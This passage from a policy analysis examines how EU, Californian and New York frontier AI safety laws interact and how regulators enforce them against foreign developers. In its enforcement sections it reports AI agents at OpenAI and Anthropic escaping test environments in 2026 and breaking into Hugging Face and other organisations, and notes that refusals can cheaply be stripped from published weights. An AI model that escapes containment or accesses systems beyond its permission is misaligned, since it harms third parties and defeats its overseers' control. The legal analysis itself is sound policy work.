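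The third case, *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021), came before the EU's Court of Justice under the EU blocking statute. The EU adopted this regulation in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and updated it in 2018 when the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran. It applies to the foreign laws listed in its annex, in five main ways:

1. A European company whose interests a listed law affects must tell the Commission within 30 days.
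2. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on a listed law.
3. European companies may not comply with a listed law, even if no foreign official has ordered them to.
4. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests or the EU's.
5. A company that loses money because of a listed law can sue to recover it from whoever caused the loss.

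Telekom Deutschland supplied telephone and internet lines to the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. It cancelled the contracts in November 2018, soon after the United States reimposed its sanctions. Its parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States, so the sanctions gave Telekom Deutschland a strong reason to drop the bank. The company did not explain the cancellation.

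The Court held that a company may normally cancel a contract without explaining why. But if the evidence suggests that it acted to comply with a listed American law, the company must prove that it had another reason. A national court can annul a cancellation that breaks the regulation, unless annulment would cause the company disproportionate losses. In judging whether the losses are disproportionate, the national court should consider whether the company had asked the Commission for permission to comply with the American law, which Telekom had not done.

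The practical lesson of *Rogers* and *Bank Melli* is that developers should seek permission early and keep a record of doing so. A developer that faced both an American export order and an Article 92 demand should apply for a licence at once and offer the Commission whatever it could lawfully provide in the meantime. If a court assessed the demand as in *Aérospatiale*, a request for the results of one cybersecurity test would be easier to defend than a request for all of a model's source code. But an American precedent does not bind European judges, and good faith does not guarantee leniency, as the Chinese auditors' case before the SEC's judge showed.

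### How many true conflicts exist

No two AI safety duties in the table contradict each other in every case. Four pairs could become true conflicts, but only after a further event, such as an export order, a decision to classify information or a refusal by Beijing to let documents leave China. The contradictions would therefore come from secrecy and export controls rather than from differences between the safety laws, which counts against the prediction that incompatible safety duties will split the market. A government can also create a true conflict quickly, without passing a statute.

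Most of the pending measures would not create one:

- **The GRANITE and HOMEFRONT bills** restrict American courts and agencies and leave developers free to obey foreign regulators.
- **The FTC's warning letters** threaten companies that apply foreign restrictions to Americans. If courts accepted that theory, a developer could limit most restrictions to Europe. It could not easily do so with a European duty that changed how it trained its only model, so it might have to train a second.
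- **A federal law overriding state AI laws** would remove duties, not add contradictory ones.
- **The Remote Access Security Act** would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' use of certain technology over the internet. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks the department lacks this power today. The bill would not itself contradict European law, but it would make orders like the one of June 2026 harder to challenge.

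The EU could create a true conflict with its blocking statute, which forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. The Commission can add laws to the annex unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. If it added the American export rules for AI, the statute would forbid an American developer's Irish subsidiary to stop serving European customers in order to comply with those rules, while the rules would forbid the American parent to let it continue. The subsidiary could ask the Commission for permission to comply with the American rules, but would have to obey the statute until it received an answer. The statute would not bind the parent in California, which controls the model and could switch it off.

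### When duties that add up still reduce safety

A developer might obey every law and still become less safe, because reporting takes up the time of the specialists who test for dangerous capabilities. They are often the only people who know enough to answer regulators' questions about the tests, and companies cannot quickly hire many more of them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has twelve specialists in biological misuse and releases four major models a year. After each release, three regulators each require a separate report that takes two specialists a month to prepare. The reports use 24 of the team's 144 working months, or a sixth of its time. A single report accepted by all three regulators would use only eight. Spending the other sixteen months testing models could do more for safety than any detail in the separate reports.

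Additional reports also create more copies of dangerous information. A thief could learn how someone bypassed a model's safeguards by stealing a report from regulators in Brussels, Albany or Sacramento, as well as from the company. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, but both states can share them with other government bodies.

However, the burden is easy to exaggerate. Some of this work directly improves safety, since a developer that must analyse the root cause of an incident for the AI Office may learn how to prevent the next one. California and New York also let developers put the required information in the system card, a document that many already publish with a new model. Völkerrechtsblog argues that large companies can easily afford separate compliance teams for each country, and worries mainly about medium-sized ones. Large companies can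 hire enough lawyers, but it is less clear that they can hire enough technical specialists, who are scarce. Developers could help settle this by publishing how much time their safety staff spend on repeated reporting.

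## Whether one set of safety practices can serve every market

A developer that can obey every safety law might still do so with different models, safeguards or documents in different countries. *California Dreaming* (2026), an article by the Singapore law firm TSMP, argues that this won't happen because AI companies "cannot bifurcate their core models" and will follow the strictest rules that matter commercially, which will often be California's. That is plausible for the model itself, but much safety work is done outside the model, and a developer can vary some of that work by country very cheaply.

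### Which parts a developer can vary

| Part of safety work | Can it differ by country? | Cost of varying it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Only if the developer trains a second model | Very high |
| Evaluation | The results describe the model everywhere, but a developer can release it elsewhere before finishing one country's tests | Sales lost during the delay |
| Securing the weights | Only if copies in some countries get weaker protection | Little saved, and a thief needs only one copy |
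| Written safety framework | Yes | Very low |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Low, mostly staff time |
| Product features and filters | Yes, by the user's location | Low |
| Internal use | Yes, by where staff work | Moderate, if teams cannot share a model |

A developer can vary the timing of safety work, such as evaluation, without varying its content. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, the EU Code recommends giving outside evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before its release. A developer could launch immediately in America and four weeks later in Europe. If it earned $1.5 billion a year in the EU, it would take in about $115 million there in four weeks, but the delay would cost it only the part that depended on having the newest model.

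By contrast, Google bases its security for a model's weights on the model's capabilities, not on the countries where it sells the model. In April 2026 it raised the standard for models that pose serious misuse risks, adding background checks for staff with sensitive access and round-the-clock incident response (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026)).

Safety practices for the internal use of models may vary most between markets, because the laws differ. California and New York regulate internal use, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act does not specify whether its duties cover it. A company could therefore use a powerful model in its Californian offices for months, and have to send risk summaries to the state, before it clearly had any duties for that model under the EU Act.

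### Products that reached Europe late

Developers have often varied what they offer Europeans, and when.

| Product | Available elsewhere | Available in the EU | Stated obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Ireland's data protection regulator wanted a privacy assessment |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, at first for text chat only | Regulators' concerns about training on Europeans' posts |
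| Meta's Llama models that process images | September 2024 | Not licensed to EU developers; the April 2025 models had the same restriction | Uncertainty about data protection law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | The Digital Markets Act |
| Live translation through Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | The Digital Markets Act |

Four of the five arrived after delays of three to eighteen months. The exception is only partial, because Meta's licence still let Europeans use products that other companies had built on the restricted models.

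Some of these explanations come from companies that wanted the laws changed and so stood to gain by blaming them for delays. Meta planned to release its image models in Britain, whose data protection law is very close to the EU's, so the wording of the law cannot have been the whole reason. Meta complained mainly about how long European regulators took to say what the law allowed.

None of the stated obstacles was a frontier safety duty. OpenAI released GPT-5 in both Europe and America five days after those duties took effect. The most disruptive withdrawal of a frontier model, in June 2026, followed an American export order. Europeans do get some AI products late, but so far privacy and competition law have caused the delays.

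### What companies did with European privacy law

Privacy law offers a longer record of whether companies extend European rules to everyone. Researchers have measured this in several ways since the GDPR took effect in May 2018.

*The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices* (van Eijk, Asghari and colleagues, 2019) checked whether 1,500 European, American and Canadian websites showed a cookie notice when visited from each of 18 countries. About 40% of the sites had one. A site's domain, such as .de or .ca, explained much of the variation, while the visitor's location generally did not, which suggests that most sites followed one set of rules for all their visitors. But .com sites treated visitors from inside and outside the EU differently. This exception matters for frontier developers, which resemble international .com businesses more than local sites.

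A site can easily display a notice, but the notice is little evidence of what happens to the data. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) tracked the requests that more than 110,000 websites sent to outside companies, such as advertisers, from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Sites substantially reduced these requests, including sites that the GDPR did not bind. If nearly every site changed, however, no unaffected group remains to show what would have happened without the law.

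Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR*, compared earlier and later versions of 6,278 privacy policies. Companies inside and outside the EU had rewritten their policies extensively, but the changes were larger in the EU. The policies had also become considerably longer.

Large companies made different choices. Microsoft announced in May 2018 that it would extend the GDPR's main consumer rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook changed its terms that spring to move the contracts of about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its American one, so the GDPR would not cover them.

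On this evidence, European rules spread furthest when they change something that all users share, such as a website's code. Legal rights spread less reliably because a company can grant or withhold them by contract. For AI, this suggests that security and testing practices are more likely to spread than a user's right to complain. The analogy is loose, though, because thousands of companies run websites but only a handful train frontier models, so a different decision by one developer would change the result.

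### Who signed the EU Code

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

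The companies' views of the Code differed, even among those that signed it. Anthropic said the Code advanced principles of transparency and safety that the company had long supported. Google signed while warning of unintended consequences. xAI praised the part that promotes safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach (The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)). Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

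Companies also had a practical reason to sign. The Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, which makes their position more predictable. A company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

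Meta's refusal to sign the EU's Code of Practice does not exempt it from the safety duties or prove that its practices differ. xAI's partial signature is more informative. xAI rejected two of the Code's three chapters but accepted the safety chapter, which suggests that the frontier duties required little that it was unwilling to do.

### One framework or several

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the clearest case of one document serving two sets of rules. It is both the framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. It should need few changes to serve New York's RAISE Act as well.

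OpenAI built this framework by combining the two laws' categories. Its definition of systemic risk includes California's threshold for catastrophic harm. Its list of risks includes harmful manipulation (such as election interference), which the EU Code covers and California's law does not.

Some practices still differ by jurisdiction. OpenAI's Irish company is responsible for complying with the EU Code, and an American company for complying with SB 53. OpenAI also promises to update its report on a model when new evidence undermines the model's safety case, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act. An update written for the EU would presumably inform OpenAI's decisions in California too, since it would concern the same model.

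Anthropic separates its documents by purpose instead of by country. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary (Anthropic). Google has kept one framework for everything. A staff member at the research organisation GovAI, writing about Google's update, tentatively welcomes that choice and thinks the separate compliance documents were unnecessary.

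Harmful manipulation works as a rough tracer of European influence, because the EU Code names it and the American laws do not:

- **OpenAI** did not list it among the tracked or research categories of its voluntary framework in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), but lists it in the framework it wrote for regulators.
- **Anthropic** did not mention it when it announced its compliance framework in December 2025. By July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Anthropic included it in its description of the same framework.
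- **Google** had listed it by September 2025, soon after signing the Code.
- **Meta**, which refused to sign, names three areas of catastrophic risk in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and manipulation is not one of them.

The pattern fits European influence, although four companies are a small sample and Google may have had its own reasons. The influence can also be shallow. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects to deal with the risk mainly by monitoring use after release, so the Code has led the company to name the risk but not yet to develop much of a test for it.

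### The three texts compared

| | EU Code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework** | Developers decide whether to proceed with a model by judging whether its risks are acceptable | Developers publish a framework and follow it | Similar, but in more detail |
| **Evaluation** | Evaluators need adequate access, time, staff and computing power | Developers summarise their risk assessments | Same as California |
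| **Incidents** | Includes serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; requires analysis of root causes | Narrower list; short description | Same list as California, with a faster deadline |
| **Outside review** | Independent evaluators test each new model, with exceptions | Developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators | Same as California |

The Code exempts a model from outside review if it is as safe as one already assessed, or if its developer cannot find qualified evaluators. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that California's legislators added a requirement for outside review in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, and that New York's legislators dropped theirs after fierce opposition. Illinois kept the requirement in a bill approved in 2026.

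The texts' requirements overlap most on producing documents and least on letting outsiders check them. A developer that follows the Code on all four points will meet most of the two states' requirements, but one that meets only California's will fall well short of the Code.

The clearest case of borrowing is New York's law, which draws on California's. The American laws also took their compute threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which EU negotiators used as a benchmark too, according to CSIS. It is harder to show that California borrowed directly from the Code. In August 2025 OpenAI's global affairs chief wrote to Governor Newsom that the Code already imposed requirements similar to many California was considering, and asked the state to treat the Code's signatories as compliant (Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State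 Law Compliance*). California's final law accepts only federal substitutes, and only for incident reports.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that the dangers named in SB 53 closely parallel those in the framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee. This similarity does not necessarily mean that one copied the other, since California legislators and Chinese officials could have independently concluded that biological weapons belong on such a list.

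### Why the practices are alike

Frontier developers began adopting similar safety practices before the laws were passed. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve had done so by December 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes these voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the Californian, New York and EU rules.

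CSIS adds that many of the same people helped write the rules. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported an earlier Californian bill and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another group and co-wrote California's official report on frontier AI. The same companies also lobbied in every capital. CSIS concludes that the similarity "likely does not stem" from a Brussels effect.

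That conclusion is right about the basic form of the rules but too strong for what companies do now. Prior practice cannot easily explain why OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance documents include manipulation while Meta's framework does not. The law also seems to have affected timing, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five leading American developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

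Developers may do part of the security work because customers ask for it. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold certificates for international management standards, which business customers often request from software suppliers anywhere in the world. But these certificates cover general information security and management much better than they cover whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

Practices that rest on voluntary commitments can disappear when a company changes its mind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful competitors take the lead. It also removed radiological and nuclear risks from its voluntary policy. Those risks remain in its compliance framework, which suggests that legislation can keep a risk covered after a company would have dropped it. SB 53 did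 not preserve the promise to pause, because it requires a developer to follow its own compliance framework but does not require the framework to include such a promise.

### Whether the common practice makes models safer

The best evidence that a framework changed a model comes from Anthropic's assessment of its own policy. Anthropic (2026) says that its voluntary policy prompted it to develop classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the stronger safeguards in May 2025, and some other companies have since added similar ones. These changes came before SB 53 took effect and before the EU's duties applied, so they are better evidence for frameworks than for laws requiring them.

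Outside ratings are discouraging. CSIS cites a rating by the research group SaferAI in which the best company scored 34% for the maturity of its risk management, and a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index says that frameworks still have "weak teeth", and that some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. These ratings depend heavily on what companies publish, so they could underrate a careful company that publishes little or overrate a careless one whose documents are well written.

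The American laws are weakest on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether a developer follows its framework, and must rely on whistleblowers, journalists and the suspicions of its attorney general. It is also unclear what would count as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). If a developer promises "appropriate" safeguards in its framework, an official would struggle to prove that it had broken that promise.

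Even with better audits, it would be hard to tell from test results how dangerous a model is. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to show that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high either, and laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Three regulators could therefore accept the same evaluation and still not know how high the risk is.

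OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code and published frameworks, but AI agents at both companies still broke out in summer 2026. These failures show that the common practice is insufficient, but it may still have some value, since nobody knows how many such incidents would have happened without the frameworks.

Researchers could learn more by testing models than by grading documents. They could send the same dangerous requests to successive models from signatories and from Meta, and compare how often the safeguards fail before and after the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Meta differs from the signatories in other ways, including its history of publishing weights, so the comparison would need several generations of models to be convincing.

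## Whether a regulator can make a foreign developer obey

A safety law changes a foreign developer's behavior only if the developer has something to lose by ignoring it. This is usually money, offices or customers in the regulator's country, because a regulator cannot send inspectors or bailiffs abroad.

### The regulator's levers, from weakest to strongest

1. **Information requests.** The European Commission can fine a developer for a misleading answer as well as for a refusal, notes Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Before the Commission had this power, the EU spent months asking for Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company agreed to share in June 2026.
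2. **A local representative.** The regulator has someone nearby to deal with, but the representative may own little that it could seize.
3. **Fines.** The EU treaties make the Commission's fines enforceable through the courts of all 27 member states. If a developer does not pay, those courts can seize its bank balances or the money its European customers owe it. Under the AI Act, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.
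4. **Restriction of a model.** The Commission can ask a developer to limit a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls this a request, but a developer that refuses risks a fine.
5. **Exclusion from the market.** A government can block a developer's whole service, have its apps removed from app stores, or punish local organisations that use it. The developer loses all its local revenue, and its customers lose the product.

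All of these take staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the Office's 140 people worked on safety. The Commission also plans to help build European capacity for outside evaluation of advanced models, which would support the Office.

### Why foreign courts will not collect the fine

If a developer has no assets in the EU, the Commission would need a court in the developer's country to collect a fine, and that court would almost certainly refuse. Courts often enforce foreign judgments that settle private claims, but they have traditionally refused to collect foreign taxes and fines. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote for the US Supreme Court in 1825 that the "Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". California's statute on foreign money judgments excludes fines and other penalties.

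One reason American courts refuse to collect foreign fines is that punishment is an exercise of state power. An American court that collected an EU fine would be helping the EU exercise that power in the United States. Learned Hand, who later wrote the *Alcoa* opinion, gave another reason in a 1929 tax case. A court asked to enforce another state's public law would have to decide whether that law was acceptable, and Hand thought judges should not judge how another state governs itself. If American courts collected some governments' fines, they would have to explain to other governments why they would not collect theirs.

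Whether a Californian court will enforce a foreign penalty depends largely on who receives the money. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that California's exclusion of foreign fines and penalties did not cover a French penalty of about €2 million, because the money was for a copyright owner and not for the French state. A hospital in Lyon that won compensation from a developer could therefore ask a Californian court to enforce the judgment, although that court would first check whether the French court had proper jurisdiction over the developer. The Commission could not use this route to enforce a fine for the same incident.

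### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 for breaking European data protection law. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had ignored its order, and the Netherlands fined the company €30.5 million in 2024. These fines total €95.7 million.

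By October 2025, none of the four authorities had announced that it had collected any of this. Clearview said it had no office or customers in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, partly because a criminal case can allow authorities to act against managers personally when they travel to Europe.

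Britain's data protection regulator had similar trouble. It fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal overturned the fine the next year because it thought British law did not cover the company's services to foreign police. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back. More than three years after issuing the fine, the regulator had established that the law applied but had not collected any of the money.

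Clearview could ignore regulators in Rome and Paris, but two other approaches achieved more. Sweden fined its own police about €250,000 for using Clearview, which discouraged local customers without requiring enforcement against the company. Clearview, an American company, could not ignore American courts, and in 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave Americans in its database a 23% stake, then worth about $52 million.

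### The largest fine OpenAI could face

OpenAI is in a very different position because it sells to Europeans every day. Its revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion, CNBC reported. The calculation needs three assumptions:

- The Commission fines OpenAI in 2026, so 2025 is the "preceding financial year" on which the Act bases the ceiling. A fine in 2027 would use 2026 revenue, which is probably much higher.
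- The Commission imposes the full 3%.
- OpenAI earns 15% of its revenue in the EU. This is Siegmann and Anderljung's 2022 estimate of the EU's share of the global AI market, since OpenAI does not publish its own figure.

The maximum fine is then $393 million, or about a fifth of OpenAI's annual EU revenue of about $1.97 billion.

The maximum fine as a share of a developer's EU revenue depends only on how much of its total revenue comes from the EU. If OpenAI earned 10% of its revenue in the EU, the maximum fine would equal 30% of a year's EU revenue. If it earned 25% there, the fine would equal 12%. The fine would exceed a full year's EU revenue only if the EU provided less than 3% of a developer's total revenue.

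A company in this position would rather pay the fine than leave Europe, but it is less certain that the fine would make it obey. Suppose skipping some safety work let OpenAI release a model early and earn an extra $500 million worldwide, and the company saw a 50% chance of the maximum fine. The expected fine would be about $197 million, so breaking the law would still be profitable. Restriction is a stronger threat, because a ban on all of OpenAI's models would cost it more than the maximum fine after about ten weeks. A ban on one model would take longer to cost that much, since some customers would switch to another OpenAI model.

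The maximum fine is far higher for Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025, so 3% would be $12.1 billion if the Commission counted the whole group's revenue, as it does in competition cases. Most of that revenue comes from advertising and has little to do with selling access to models.

### The first test of the AI Act

The break-ins of summer 2026 were the Act's first test. One of OpenAI's agents escaped its test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Google disclosed a similar incident in September. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic.

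Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and whether they run the models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

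On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. Stanciuc adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisation based in the EU. Its spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic too. On 14 October it sent them formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Axios, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The FTC does not have to show that a company in San Francisco is within its territory. Its inquiry makes it harder for the US government to argue that the European Commission's inquiry merely harasses American companies.

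### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development that a developer does before placing a model on the market. Its preamble, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies this exclusion to both product-oriented and purely scientific research. The European Commission says on its website that the Act does not cover research, development and prototyping before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests.

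An unnamed Commission official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. This argument bases jurisdiction on effects, which has little support in the Act. Whether the Act covers a model depends on whether it is supplied to the European market, and the clause on output used in Europe covers only finished AI systems. Hugging Face has European customers, so there may be an effect on the EU market, but a court would still need a basis for jurisdiction in the Act's text.

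The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the Act uses this phrase for temporary testing outside the laboratory to gather data and check that a system conforms to the rules. An agent that escapes by accident and attacks a real company has left the laboratory, but not for that purpose, so this limit on the exclusion does not help the Commission. According to the article, hospital software that collects live patient data may already count as a real-world test, even if it shows nobody its results. A developer that deliberately tested an agent on the open internet would have a weaker defence than one whose agent broke out of a sealed environment.

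The Commission also told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) describes the obligations in the same way. On this view, a developer that later sells a model in Europe could have broken the Act months before the sale. The argument is much harder to apply to a model that is never sold, and OpenAI's technical report says an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that such models are exempt.

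According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission's guidelines already count some internal uses of a model as placing it on the market. These include use in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Pistillo (2025) goes further in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, arguing that the Act generally covers a model once its developer has built it into a system and started using that system. Pistillo distinguishes testing a model before deployment, which is exempt, from using it to do a job, such as writing code for its successor.

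A separate exemption covers models built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets it by analogy with EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as controlled experiments with less than one tonne of a substance a year and treats scaling up production in a pilot plant as product development. On that reading, a small model trained to study how deception arises would be exempt, but one that improves the company's next product would not. Pistillo accepts that the whole question remains open. One difficulty is that the Act refers to a developer's "own use in the Union", which does not obviously describe a model running in California, although its output might reach staff in a European office.

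The Commission may do better to focus on models that the companies already sell in Europe. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that the Commission check whether the companies kept their promises under the Code of Practice, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. Bloomberg's sources also said that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment. The Commission would not have to prove that the Act covers every experiment, but it would still have to explain how a failure in testing one model broke a duty that applies to another.

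The dispute also affects an earlier incident. The Commission has said that OpenAI failed to report an escape in May 2026, as Soares notes. If the Act did not cover models in testing, OpenAI may have had no duty to report it.

Even if the Commission won the legal argument, it would have no obvious remedy. Pandit points out that a developer can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut the model down and now uses another. Ordering a model withdrawn from the European market would achieve nothing if it was never offered there. Pandit raises the possibility of requiring developers to keep models off the internet until they have solved the safety problem. That would address the danger more directly, but it would also regulate work in a Californian laboratory, so the US government would probably object to it more than to a fine.

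### Models that nobody can recall

The Act covers developers that publish a model's weights. Uploading a model to a public repository can count as placing it on the market, according to Freshfields, and the partial exemption for open-source models does not apply to those with systemic risk. But the power to withdraw or recall a model is much less effective after publication, because the developer no longer controls the weights. When someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers, Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating.

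A regulator also cannot easily pursue the people who alter the model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it takes on none of the provider's duties.

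The regulator therefore has its best chance to act before the model is published, and its leverage depends on how much the developer earns locally. Meta sells a great deal of advertising in Europe, so the Commission could collect a fine if Meta published a dangerous model without proper tests. A developer with no European business could publish the same model and ignore the fine.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

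DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, publishes its models' weights and also runs a chatbot. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked what the chatbot did with Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January, and the next day the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

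DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. It appointed a local agent in February 2025, admitted that it had partly neglected Korean privacy law, and suspended new downloads at the regulator's recommendation. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent. The app returned in April with a revised privacy policy. DeepSeek later negotiated in Italy too, where the competition authority closed a separate case in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot could give false answers.

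These cases show that a Chinese developer may change its service to keep foreign users, but they concerned privacy and consumer protection problems, which are easier to fix than how a developer trains a model. The Commission can also fine Chinese-owned companies. In May 2026 it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million, which Eunews (2026) reported under the heading of the Digital Services Act.

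But the measures against DeepSeek affected only its own service. Anyone in Milan could still download the weights and run the model on their own computer. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 that answered questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. Others could use similar methods to remove safeguards against weapons research.

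### Which gaps matter for worldwide risks

Foreign safety laws are easiest to enforce against developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep their best models on their own servers and earn a lot in the countries that regulate them. A company like Clearview can escape these laws almost entirely. Such escapes matter less for catastrophic risks than the Clearview case suggests, because training a frontier model costs so much that few developers can give up the revenue from all strict markets.

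The exceptions are developers with a large home market or government backing. If one of them publishes a model's weights, a European or Korean law can do little about the consequences. A July 2026 EU action plan, published by the Council of the EU, acknowledges that developers outside the EU produce most frontier cybersecurity capabilities and that some capabilities are available through open models.

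European law may still give defenders time to prepare. Suppose a model at an American company is the first that can find and exploit serious software flaws, and a published model can do the same nine months later. European law could help keep the first model out of attackers' hands for those nine months, while hospitals and power companies used it to repair their systems. The delay would help less against biological weapons, because new vaccines and controls on dangerous materials can take years. It would end when the second model was published, and only the government of that model's developer's home country could have required tests before then.

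Home governments are also better placed to regulate models that developers use internally. Whether EU law covers such models is open to dispute, whereas California's SB 53 expressly covers catastrophic risks from internal use, and the state can enforce it against most of the developers. But California's reporting rules may not cover an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into a foreign company's computers without hurting anyone, even though no other state is better placed to enforce such rules.
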